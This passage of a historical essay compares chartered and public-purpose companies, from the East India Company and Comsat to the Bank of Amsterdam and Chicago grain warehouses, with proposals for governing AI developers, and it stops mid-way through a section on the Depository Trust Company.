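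Control over Calcutta also proved weaker than it looked. Three of the four councillors came from outside the Company, which gave the state's nominees a majority on a council of five. (Srivastava says the Company had the majority, but the list of councillors supports Robins.) After one of the three died in 1776, Hastings, now governor-general, could get his way with his casting vote. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, and a war could begin and end in that time.

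In June 1782 Parliament called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that it would be wrong to remove him during a war. Parliament knew enough by then to want him gone, but it still depended on the Company to dismiss him.

### Whether a charter was property

In 1783 the Company again could not pay its debts. Charles James Fox and Edmund Burke proposed replacing its directors with seven commissioners appointed by Parliament. Burke argued that a commercial privilege was a trust, and that whoever held it had to answer for its use. Fox concluded that the nation could take back a trust that the Company had abused. The Company replied that its charter was a legal right like any other property. Ten years earlier, it had warned that if Parliament could override its charter, the City of London's independence was at risk too.

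Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. In 1698 the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". By 1773 they were claiming only "rights". Srivastava concludes that they no longer thought of their authority as lent by the state. The change of wording is fairly weak evidence, since any corporation facing a hostile bill would talk about its rights. Hastings was more explicit, maintaining that the Company's sovereignty over Benares came from Mughal law and custom and not from any Act of Parliament.

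Fox's bill passed the Commons, but the Lords rejected it after King George III let it be known that he would regard its supporters as enemies. Its opponents did have one good argument, which was that Fox's commissioners would have given his party control of posts in India that could make a man rich. Similar fears had protected the Company for years, because no faction wanted its rivals to have so many favours to hand out.

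William Pitt the Younger, who replaced Fox's government, created a Board of Control in his India Act of 1784. The Board had up to six government appointees and could direct the Company's civil and military affairs. One official noted with satisfaction that the directors had become "mere clerks". The Crown could also recall the Company's officials. But shareholders had little reason to resist, because the directors still made most of the appointments and Pitt helped them keep paying dividends, even though they had to borrow to do it.

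Punishing past abuses was much harder. Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, whose trial in the Lords began in 1788. The Lords acquitted him in 1795, ten years after he had left India. Two Armenian merchants, Gregore Cojamaul and Johannes Padre Rafael, had more success in an ordinary court. The Company had jailed them in 1768 for more than five months without charge, and they sailed to London and sued the former governor. In 1774 a jury found him liable for false imprisonment, though few people in Bengal could have afforded to sue there.

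### Renewal every twenty years

Parliament renewed the charter in 1793, 1813 and 1833, each time for about twenty years.

| Year | What gave Parliament leverage | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | British manufacturers wanted to export to India, and the Company could not manage without state support | Reserved at least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private merchants |
| 1813 | The Company had asked for a £2.5 million loan the year before | Ended the monopoly on trade with India but kept the one with China |
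| 1833 | Free-trade petitions had flooded in, and electoral reform had halved the Company's support in the Commons | Ended all the Company's trading but left it to govern India |

To renew its charter, the Company had to defend itself in public. Before the later renewals, parliamentary committees spent months or years questioning officials and merchants. The directors knew the charter would expire, and the loss of their monopolies shows that the threat was real.

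But the Company could grow a great deal in the twenty years between charter renewals. Although Pitt's Act had declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", Richard Wellesley, the governor-general, added about 50,000 square kilometres a year between 1798 and 1805, nearly doubling the 388,500 the Company already held. Its army grew from 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805, and its debts rose from £9 million in 1792 to £30 million in 1809. By the time the charter came up for renewal in 1813, Parliament could do little about the conquests, the army or the debts.

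The supervisor did not always try to hold the Company back. Wellesley wrote to Henry Dundas, who ran the Board of Control, that one victory would let him gratify "your voracious appetite for lands and fortresses". The Board could read the Company's letters and direct its policy, but these powers did little to restrain a war that Dundas welcomed.

The people pressing for change were mostly British manufacturers and merchants who wanted the Company's trade, so Parliament gradually took the trade away and left the Company its army and taxes. The people who paid those taxes had no vote. Free trade did not help them much either, because Parliament raised duties on Indian cloth in 1813 as it opened the Indian market to British exporters. Dhaka's textile exports to Britain stopped within about four years.

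Parliament also had nobody ready to replace the Company as India's government. It could credibly threaten to end the Company's trade monopoly because private merchants could take over the trade the same day, but refusing to let the Company govern would have meant building a new administration on the other side of the world. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, so they had little to lose if the Company governed badly. Stern quotes Thomas Babington Macaulay, a member of Parliament who would later work for the Company in India, calling it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should run an empire.

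In 1853 Parliament stopped setting an end date and let the Company govern until further notice. Four years later Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858. Shareholders kept receiving dividends until the Company dissolved in 1874.

### The Jameson Raid

Britain went back to chartered companies in the 1880s to keep other European powers out of parts of Africa without spending much. In 1889 it chartered the British South Africa Company, founded by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, and let it make treaties, govern territory and keep a police force. Two dukes sat on the board to reassure the public, but Rhodes made the important decisions in Africa. From 1890 he was also prime minister of the neighbouring Cape Colony, which made him one of the officials best placed to watch the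 company he ran.

Rhodes wanted to bring down the government of the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic with the richest goldfields in the world. On 29 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, led several hundred men across the border, most of them company police. He expected British residents of Johannesburg to rise in support, but they did not, and he surrendered on 2 January.

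Jameson had set out from a strip of land that the Colonial Office had recently let the company take over, officially to protect a railway. Historians still argue about how much the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, knew. A Commons committee cleared him in 1897 and censured Rhodes, but it failed to obtain some of the telegrams that might have settled the question. Rhodes had resigned as prime minister, and Jameson went briefly to prison. The government put the company's police under an officer of the Crown.

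The company kept its charter and governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923. Much as with the East India Company, the British government did not want to spend the money needed to take over. The raid had left the territory almost without police, and the Ndebele rose against company rule within three months. Parliament learned what Rhodes was doing with his police without needing twenty years of accounts, but only after the invasion had failed.

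### The Second Bank of the United States

The United States had its own charter fight, over a company whose power came from money. In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years. The Bank held the government's deposits, and people could pay federal taxes with its notes. In return it paid the government a fee and moved public money around the country without charge. The government owned a fifth of the shares and appointed five of the 25 directors.

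President Andrew Jackson distrusted the Bank, and its president, Nicholas Biddle, decided to seek renewal of its charter in 1832, four years early. Biddle's allies thought Jackson would not dare refuse just before an election. Congress passed the bill, Jackson vetoed it, and the Bank then helped pay for the campaign against him, printing and distributing speeches and pamphlets. It had already lent money to congressmen and newspaper editors. Biddle was using the resources of a publicly chartered bank to influence the people who would decide on its charter, as Jackson accused him of doing. Biddle thought he was defending a useful institution against an ignorant attack, and many later economists have had some sympathy with him.

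Jackson won the election and took it as permission to go further. In 1833 he stopped placing federal deposits in the Bank, after dismissing a Treasury secretary who refused to give the order. Biddle responded by calling in more loans than he needed to, hoping the distress would force Congress to give way. Instead, many businessmen blamed him, and the charter expired in 1836.

Expiry was far more effective against the Bank than against the East India Company, because the charter would lapse unless Jackson's opponents won two-thirds of each house to save it. The government could also move its money to state banks. But it chose several of them for their political connections, so Jackson got rid of a bank that was too powerful without finding a more impartial way to choose who would hold public money. For decades afterwards, the country had no institution that could do what the Bank had done.

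### When charters served the state

Charters tended to work for the government when, as in 1698, it granted them in return for something it could count, such as a loan or a fixed payment, and someone else could replace the charter holder. Governments could also enforce limits on trade fairly easily, because competitors had a strong incentive to report a company that broke them.

The trouble began when a company could use its delegated powers to get more power. The East India Company spent Bengal's taxes on soldiers, who conquered places where it could collect more taxes. Biddle could use the Bank's credit to try to win renewal of its charter. Each company knew much more than its government did. The people best placed to object were often the company's competitors or its victims, and Parliament listened to the competitors.

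Whether the charter succeeded also depends on whose interests count as the state's. Britain acquired an empire in India largely at Indian taxpayers' expense, and a minister in 1850 might have called the charter a great success. Robins judges the Company by what it did to the people it ruled, and by that measure it had failed by 1770. Smith would have called it a failure even for British consumers, because they paid too much for their tea.

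### AI companies and the East India Company

Several writers have compared technology companies with company-states. Allison Stanger argues in her essay "The AI Raj" that AI companies are taking over government functions in information, infrastructure and money, according to a summary by StratNews Global. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the East India Company, warned in the New York Times that large technology companies are gaining similar unchecked power. According to Common Dreams, he thinks governments still have the means to break them up and lack only the nerve. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, compare company-states with SpaceX, which governments rely on for access to space.

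The comparison shows how a government can come to depend on a company it meant to use, but it describes AI companies less accurately. None has a charter giving it an exclusive right to build advanced models, and none governs territory or collects taxes. The strategist Indy Johar, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Company-State*, acknowledges this and argues that their power comes instead from controlling systems that governments and economies depend on. That is probably true of the cloud companies, but a developer whose customers can switch to a competitor has much less of this power, at least for now.

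Another difference is that no company has a monopoly on AI, as a commentary in ThePrint points out. The commentary argues that this is little reassurance, because investors' valuations make sense only if one company eventually wins, and until then the companies will compete for power with each other and with the state. The rivalry of 1698 ended in a merger that left Parliament dealing with a single company for the next century.

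The biggest difference between the Company and today's AI companies may be distance. The Company's officials could start a war before London knew of the dispute, and in 1782 Parliament spent months trying and failing to remove one man in Calcutta. AI companies' executives, bank accounts and most of their data centres are within reach of American law, and the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models on the evening it sent its letter.

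The government's double role has changed much less. Dundas was supposed to restrain a company whose conquests he wanted, and in 2026 the Trump administration was judging the danger of models it wanted for its own security agencies. Today's officials can act much faster than the Board of Control could, but they have a reason to be lenient with a developer whose models they need.

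## Companies created for a public purpose, and AI proposals modelled on them

A legislature can create a company for a job it wants done, and write the company's purpose, shareholders and board into the law. The company still raises private money and tries to make a profit, but the law limits who can control its managers, which is meant to make it harder for them to stray from the public purpose. With the East India Company, by contrast, Parliament spent much of the company's history trying to attach public duties to a business that merchants had set up for themselves.

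In 1962, the United States created a satellite company to serve a public purpose. In the 1990s, it sold a government uranium business to private shareholders but left it with a public job, and that went much worse. Several AI proposals borrow from arrangements like these, though not always the parts that worked.

### Comsat

In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted a worldwide satellite system, partly to beat the Soviet Union at something in space and to win over developing countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that officials feared a monopoly by AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, which they expected to serve only rich countries. The Defense Department favoured private ownership because it thought that would be quicker, while the State and Justice departments wanted public ownership.

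Levin (1965), *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, explained that Congress compromised by rejecting government ownership and letting the telephone companies have a share of the satellite system but not all of it. Lee Loevinger, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, told the COMSAT History Project, a collection of interviews, that he had suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors, and that this helped break a deadlock in the Senate. The public directors were therefore partly a way to get the bill passed, which may explain why the law said so little about what they should do.

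In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress authorised a private, for-profit company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). It reserved half the shares for communications carriers approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and left the rest for the public. No shareholder other than a carrier could own more than 10%. The carriers and the public shareholders each elected six directors, and the president appointed three more with the Senate's consent.

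Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, expected the three presidential appointees to hold the balance of power, since they could decide any vote on which the carriers and the public shareholders disagreed. He also noted that the 10% limit did not apply to carriers, and that two large carriers could elect all six of the carriers' directors between them, although neither could vote for more than three. Comsat sold $200 million of shares in 1964, and a director elected by AT&T told the COMSAT History Project that AT&T had bought somewhat over $50 million of them. AT&T filled three of the carriers' six seats, ITT filled two, and a Hawaiian telephone company filled the last.

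Congress also gave the FCC extensive outside control over Comsat. The FCC regulated Comsat's charges, approved its borrowing, and had to ensure that every authorised carrier got fair access to the satellites and that suppliers could compete for contracts. Congress expressly reserved the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time, so Comsat could hardly argue, as the East India Company had, that its privileges were its property.

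### What the public directors achieved

The Attorney General decided in 1962 that the president's appointees held private offices. They were not meant to take instructions from the government, and Schrader found some sign in the legislative history that Congress expected them to owe their duty to the company.

In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, Comsat's corporate secretary, said the board worked by consensus and put off a vote if any director was unhappy. He could recall very few recorded disagreements. In one, a director opposed a partnership with IBM, and in another, a Chicago banker wanted his own bank to handle Comsat's share transfers, but neither dispute was about serving poor countries or keeping charges low.

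Presidents do not seem to have chosen Comsat directors to oversee the company on the public's behalf. The White House (1975) announced the reappointment of Frederic Donner, a former head of General Motors. The White House (1988) put forward Thomas Griscom, who had just left his job as the president's communications assistant. Comsat reported that one of the three seats filled by the president was vacant at its 1981 annual meeting. These are only a few examples, and Donner may have questioned management well in private. But in 1980 the FCC told Congress that Comsat's delegations to international bodies needed a government representative to protect the public interest. If the FCC was right, three presidential appointees on the board had not been enough, though Quello (1980), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, doubted that the representative was necessary.

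The FCC had more visible effects. In 1963 it criticised the board for being slow to sell shares to the public, and it approved a $600,000 loan on condition that Comsat spend $500,000 of it on research and design. Its control over borrowing let it influence the company without a seat on the board, and Comsat complained that the FCC was doing the directors' job.

The carriers were a harder problem because they were Comsat's main owners, customers and competitors. AT&T helped at first by persuading European telephone authorities, who were unsure about dealing with a new American company, to take Comsat seriously. A board committee reviewed Comsat's contracts with companies that had directors on its board, to guard against favouritism.

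Then the carriers began selling their shares but kept all six of their seats on Comsat's board. Comsat asked Congress for help, and in *Public Law 91-3* (1969) Congress tied the number of seats to the carriers' holdings. The carriers would have five seats if they owned less than 45% of the shares, and none if they owned less than 8%. AT&T sold its shares in 1973, after the FCC made the sale a condition of AT&T running its own domestic satellite business. Congress had misjudged who would want to own Comsat, but the mistake was easy to fix because the company also wanted it fixed. According to govinfo, the US government's site for official publications, the rules on Comsat's board lapsed in March 2000. Lockheed Martin bought the company that year.

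### Intelsat

Comsat was created to build a satellite system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites. Comsat held the American share and managed the system for all the members, hiring other companies to develop the technology.

Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60%, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely.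 In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The United States had secured favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, members capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff, finishing in 1979. Comsat had expected to lose that role and by then had spent years looking for other business.

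Comsat gave up managing Intelsat's satellites on schedule, which is unusual for a private company with a public job. The other members had reason to insist on it, since Comsat was managing their satellites while representing the largest owner, and they had the votes to help write the new terms. Intelsat could also hire its own managers to replace Comsat. By 2000, Intelsat had 143 members and 17 satellites (FCC, 2000). Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables had weakened it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

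### The United States Enrichment Corporation

Enriching uranium raises its share of the isotope that reactors need, and enriching it further makes material for bombs. In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) as a government company to take over federal enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio. The next year the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made by diluting uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The deal was to use up 500 tonnes of weapons-grade material, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over twenty years. The government made USEC its agent for the purchases.

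In July 1998 the government sold USEC to private shareholders, for about $1.9 billion in all, but left it as the agent for buying Russian fuel. USEC sold that fuel to the same power companies that bought the output of its own plants. Each Russian shipment therefore reduced the plants' production and raised their cost per unit. USEC had also agreed in 1996 to fixed prices for five years, and by 1999 the market price had fallen below them. The country wanted as much Russian uranium as it could get, while USEC's shareholders would have been better off with less. Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had opposed the sale for this reason.

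USEC asked the government for about $200 million to cover its losses and considered giving up the role. The government refused, and in December 1999 the company decided to stay on. Either side could end the arrangement on 30 days' notice, but USEC would have been hard to replace. A new agent would have had to sell a huge quantity of fuel in competition with USEC, which already supplied most American reactors.

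The sale also disrupted the deal with Russia. The government had given USEC large stocks of natural uranium, and the prospect of the company selling them helped push down uranium prices. Russia was entitled to natural uranium as part of its payment and could not sell it on good terms, so it suspended deliveries in 1998. Congress had to spend $325 million on Russian uranium to revive the deal.

USEC had also promised to keep both its plants open until 2005 unless its credit rating fell below investment grade. That happened in 2000, and the company stopped enriching uranium in Ohio the following year. An exception for financial trouble may have been necessary to attract investors, but it released the company when the government most needed the promise.

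The Russian programme still worked. The two governments approved prices linked to the market from 2003, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013, completing the 500 tonnes. USEC closed its Kentucky plant that year and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Old, energy-intensive plants, an expensive attempt to replace them and weak demand after the Fukushima accident contributed more to the bankruptcy than the Russian deal did. The conflict of interest cost the government money and caused delays, but the programme still achieved its main purpose. An agent with no plants of its own, working for a fee, would have avoided most of these problems.

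### The weapons laboratories

The US government owns the land, buildings and weapon designs at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and contractors employ the staff and run the laboratories. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943. After repeated security and management failures, the Energy Department opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and others took over. The consortium lost the contract after further failures, including a badly packed waste drum that burst in an underground store in 2014, and a new consortium replaced it in 2018. Each time, most of the scientists kept their jobs under the new employer. The government can therefore dismiss a contractor without stopping the work, but the staff and culture stay much the same, and the University of California was a partner in both consortia.

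### An allied public-private partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest AI models together. The members might include Britain, Canada, Australia, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He compares the project to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft programme with one lead contractor, subcontractors in several countries, and access for allies that depends partly on what they pay. (He admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.)

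The partners would order a generation of AI chips in advance, probably build the data centre in the United States, and train one pilot model. If that went well, they would buy the next generation of chips and build something larger, deciding every year or two whether to continue. People in member countries could send requests to the model at a central site, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares the transfer to an enrichment plant supplying power stations under international inspection. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a power station uses up its fuel, while a licensed company could copy the weights and still have the originals.

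Belfield ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. He puts it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate.

He acknowledges several disadvantages, including that a single project would concentrate power. If every member had a vote, they might reach deadlock or outvote the United States, which might not want to share the benefits anyway. More members would also mean more chances for spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. To keep out a hostile state, staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms, which would make recruitment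 harder. Secrecy can also stop people from challenging bad assumptions, so he wants protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

Intelsat's members had a better safeguard than the one Belfield expects for his partnership. Under the 1964 agreement, the United States could not pass a budget without other members contributing at least 8.5% of the total vote. In Belfield's partnership, he thinks the US government would probably make the decisions and consult the other members, who would have no explicit say. They would have to rely on their ability to complain or leave.

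A threat to leave would be serious at first, because the project would need chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. But he suggests that if the project succeeded, manufacturers might eventually sell the most advanced chips only to the partnership. A company that left then would have nothing to train a leading model on, so the threat would weaken as the partnership became more powerful.

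The lead contractor would also be in much the same position as AT&T, helping to run the project while competing with other companies that needed the project's models. The 1962 Act gave all authorised carriers a right to fair access, with a regulator to enforce it. In Belfield's plan, companies would negotiate their terms before joining, which would help large companies more than a start-up that arrived later.

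### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought suggests Intelsat as a model for building AGI, without claiming that a multinational project is the right choice. It mainly argues that sharing a project can serve the stronger country's interests. The United States could have built a satellite system alone in 1964, and Comsat had already ordered the first satellite, but it wanted the goodwill and customers that partners would bring. Forethought thinks the case for sharing may be stronger for AI because the United States depends more on its allies for chips and talent. It also concedes that the stakes and military uses of AI are much greater.

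Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Under its proposal, the United States would have 52% of the votes, and members would forbid anyone outside the project to train the most advanced models. They would also spread control of the computing power and model weights among themselves, so that no one country could simply take over.

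This proposal keeps two of Intelsat's best features, weighted voting and avoiding early commitment to major decisions. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes and so win every ordinary vote. The rules would therefore have to require support from others for moving the model weights, changing the safety rules and choosing the operator.

The monopoly is harder to defend from Intelsat's history. Intelsat disallowed regional systems at first, but its members' armed forces had their own satellites, and domestic and regional systems and cables eventually competed with it. Members could press Intelsat to lower its prices because they had alternatives. A successful ban on outside training would remove that pressure. The monopoly is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's own 2024 paper, which tentatively opposed a single Western project.

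Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions and technical data, which was one of the main attractions for the Europeans. An AGI project could not safely copy that rule. A reader who commented on an online post of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading among the members. The project could keep its methods secret, but then allies would get less for their money.

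### Public stakes in AI companies

Proposals for public shareholding would leave existing companies in place and change who owns them. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take 50% of the major AI companies is the best known. The government's control would depend on the type of shares it received. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a minority of its shares because most of his carry ten votes each. If Meta issued the government enough ordinary shares to make up half the company, the public would get half of any dividends but well under half of the votes.

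A large stake would also give the Treasury a reason to want the companies to grow, as the payments from Bengal once did. Comsat had almost the opposite design. The government held no shares, and a regulator could intervene in the company's finances. That design raised no money for the public, which people who want citizens to share in AI's profits would see as a major drawback. A government could raise money from the companies and still oversee them impartially if it kept the shares in a separate fund and gave an independent regulator power over safety. Otherwise, the officials deciding whether to delay a model would work for one of the company's largest investors.

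In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that year, the government instead got a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto publishing a model's weights or moving them abroad, without giving it any interest in the share price. But the president would hold that veto, and nothing in the design would stop him from using it to punish a company he disliked. Comsat had some protection against this because its regulator was a commission with members from both parties.

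Full nationalisation, which Ackerman supports, could keep the best feature of the weapons laboratories, because a government that owned the weights and data centres could hire a company to run them and dismiss it for carelessness. The government owned Los Alamos from the start, but it would first have to acquire the AI companies. Belfield estimates that buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and he expects fierce legal and political opposition if the government tried to take them for less.

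### China's national AI platforms

China's government has named private companies to lead parts of its AI industry without taking them over or creating new ones. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to run national platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei and Xiaomi. Each company was supposed to open tools and other resources to smaller firms in its field. In return it got official standing, which could help it win government projects and get access to public data.

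There is little good evidence on whether this worked. Baidu opened its self-driving software, Apollo, to other developers, but it had announced Apollo several months before the ministry chose the company. The ministry may simply have picked companies that were already ahead. It also did not foresee two later leaders, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Neither was on the list, and neither existed when the ministry chose its first four companies. The list did not prevent them from catching up, so the designations were much less exclusive than a charter.

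The platforms have few of Comsat's safeguards. The ministry did not create an independent regulator for them or give smaller firms a right to fair access that they could enforce in court. The title did not protect the companies either. TAL Education, which the ministry had picked for AI in education in 2019, lost most of its business in 2021 when the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted five of the chosen companies, including iFlytek and SenseTime, accusing them of helping China's government repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. If the accusation is right, the companies were serving their government's purposes, and the people under surveillance had no representatives on the companies' boards.

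## Depositories, and keeping the holder from using what it holds

USEC got into trouble because it bought Russian uranium for the government while selling enriched uranium of its own. A private firm that holds other people's money, grain or shares has a similar conflict of interest, because it can often profit by using them. If the firm also reports how much it holds, nobody else may notice when some goes missing.

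Custody involves holding an asset, using it, and certifying that it is there. A depository holds the asset and leaves its use to others. If the holder may also use the asset, it can lend or sell what belongs to someone else, and it can hide the shortfall if nobody else certifies that the asset is still there.

### The Bank of Amsterdam

The City of Amsterdam founded its Bank in 1609 to give merchants a reliable way to pay each other. Coins varied in quality, so merchants deposited good ones and settled debts by transferring balances on the Bank's books. The charter barred the Bank from lending. Merchants valued the convenience so much that bank money normally traded for nearly 5% more than ordinary coin.

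Adam Smith admired the Bank of Amsterdam's safeguards. The city's four burgomasters changed every year, and each new set checked the treasure against the books and took charge of it under oath. But the city owned the Bank and took its profits, so the burgomasters who certified the treasure also governed the city, which gained most from using it. Frost, Shin and Wierts (2020) report in *An early stablecoin?* that the Bank was lending to the Dutch East India Company as early as 1615, against its charter and without disclosing it.

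For a long time this did little harm. The loans usually covered the months between sending out one fleet and selling the cargo of another. *Death of a Reserve Currency* (Quinn and Roberds, 2014) reconstructs the Bank's unpublished accounts from the city archives and finds that coin covered 95% of deposits on average from 1775 to 1779. So when Smith praised the Bank in 1776, he was nearly right that metal fully backed its deposits, but wrong that it kept to its ban on lending.

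War with Britain began in December 1780, and the Company soon stopped repaying its loans. In 1782 it offered to turn its overdue debts into bonds, but only for creditors who lent it another 50%. The city approved, and the Bank lent a further 2.5 million florins. By the end of the year the Company owed the Bank 7.7 million. The city also took 2 million from the Bank to lend to the province of Holland. The city helped local merchants through a separate Loan Chamber, which the Bank funded entirely, because direct loans to merchants would have looked like a breach of the charter. By 1783 coin covered only 37% of deposits.

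Some depositors had better protection. Since 1683, a merchant who deposited high-quality coin had received a receipt, renewable every six months for a small fee, that let him buy the coin back. Someone without a receipt could sell his balance to another merchant but could not demand metal. Between March 1780 and January 1783, receipt holders withdrew their coin, and the amount held against receipts fell from 17 million florins to 0.3 million. Depositors without receipts were left relying on debts owed by a failing trading company.

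The market price gave outsiders some warning, but a weak one. The premium on bank money slipped from 1783 and disappeared in late 1790. Frost and colleagues estimate that raising loans from nothing to 71% of the Bank's assets, their share during the crisis, would lower the premium by less than two percentage points in the long run. In 1791 the city raised 6 million florins to rescue the Bank, then took 28% of the money back out as coin. The public learned the Bank's full position only in 1795, when the authorities installed after the French invasion published the accounts. Bank money then fell to almost 30% below ordinary coin.

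Frost and colleagues argue that Amsterdam's bank could not have supported the city's trade for so long if it had never been able to lend. The Bank of England held much less coin against its debts, but its charter gave it an open role in government finance, and Parliament more clearly backed the debts owed to it. Amsterdam took its bank's profits but never accepted full responsibility for the losses. The ban on lending made matters worse by giving officials who broke it a strong reason to keep the accounts secret.

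### Chicago's grain warehouses

In the 1850s and 1860s farmers across the Midwest sent their grain to Chicago, where warehouses stored it until merchants shipped it east. Warehouse owners issued receipts for the grain, which merchants traded almost like banknotes. Munn & Scott, one of the largest firms, could store 2.7 million bushels. It also speculated in grain, so it held the stock, traded in it and certified how much there was.

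American Heritage (1964) describes how warehouse owners abused this position. They issued receipts for grain they did not have, and spread false rumours that grain was spoiling so that receipt holders would sell cheaply to the warehouse owners' allies. From 1857 the merchants of the Chicago Board of Trade tried to send in impartial inspectors, but the warehouse owners answered that they could keep outsiders off private property. The warehouse owners also belonged to the Board and weakened its rules. They still employed the men who weighed the grain, and the Board's inspectors could enter only with the owners' consent.

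The merchants eventually asked the state to intervene. Illinois's 1870 constitution, quoted in *Munn v. Illinois*, required city warehouses to publish a weekly sworn statement of the grain in store and the receipts outstanding. Anyone could compare the two figures, but both still came from the warehouse. In 1871 the legislature added a licence requirement and a state registrar of grain. When Munn & Scott refused to take out the licence and kept the registrar out, the state sued and won $100.

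In 1872 the firm finally agreed to let in the Board's inspectors, but asked them to visit its warehouses last. It used the delay to build false floors near the tops of several bins and cover them with grain. The inspectors were satisfied until an employee told them about the false floors. Receipts for 300,000 bushels had no grain backing them. The firm went bankrupt that year after failing to corner the wheat market, and a competitor, George Armour & Co., quietly bought grain to make the receipts good.

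The firm's successors took their case against the state to the Supreme Court. On 1 March 1877 the Court upheld the state's limit on storage charges by 7 votes to 2, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that this would put nearly every business at the mercy of the legislature. The case was about prices, not false receipts, but the ruling also undermined the private-property argument that had long kept inspectors out.

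### The salad oil fraud

A lender may want a borrower's inventory as security when moving it would cost too much. In field warehousing, an outside company takes control of the inventory on the borrower's premises and issues receipts for it, which the borrower can pledge for loans. According to Today I Found Out's *The Great Salad Oil Swindle*, an American Express subsidiary in this business oversaw 138 tanks of vegetable oil from 1957 for Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, a New Jersey company run by Tino De Angelis that owned the oil.

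An independent firm with a famous name certified Allied's oil, which was sensible on paper, but the tanks stood on Allied's site and Allied's staff knew the pipes. In June 1960 a man who claimed to work the night shift telephoned the subsidiary and said the tanks held water. According to Foerster (2024), he also explained that the measuring weight was lowered into a metal chamber of real oil while water filled the rest of the tank.

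The subsidiary sent inspectors without warning. They found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and water in all five tanks they managed to check. They stopped for the weekend, and when they came back, the other tanks looked fine. A later report blamed the water on broken steam pipes, and the subsidiary carried on as before. It had about 500 accounts in the late 1950s, but all its profit came from two companies that De Angelis owned, so it had a strong reason to accept the explanation.

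Allied collapsed in November 1963 after betting heavily on rising oil prices. The receipts covered twice as much vegetable oil as existed in the United States. When someone opened the tap on one tank, seawater ran out for 12 days. A broker, Ira Haupt & Co., went bankrupt because it had lent Allied large sums against the receipts, according to a court opinion published by Leagle. One lender explained that his firm had dealt with American Express and not with "this Tino character". Creditors claimed more than $150 million, nearly the entire stock market value of American Express, which eventually settled for $60 million.

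Munn & Scott and De Angelis both exploited the time between one inspection and the next. An inspector who checks every bin or tank on the same day, all the way to the bottom, is much harder to fool. Insiders revealed both frauds, though American Express's subsidiary was told about De Angelis three years before his fraud came out and persuaded itself that the report was wrong.

### The American securities depository

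The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds most American shares and bonds for banks and brokers, has so far avoided this kind of failure. Wall Street created it in 1973 after a paperwork crisis. Brokers had been sending paper certificates across Manhattan by messenger, and trading grew so fast that in 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays to let them catch up. Now any remaining certificates stay where they are, and DTC records transfers by changing the entries in its books.

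Companies register the shares in the name of DTC's nominee, Cede & Co. DTC records how many belong to each bank or broker, and an agent working for the company that issued the shares keeps a separate register. The totals have to match:

shares registered to Cede & Co. = the sum of all the banks' and brokers' balances at DTC

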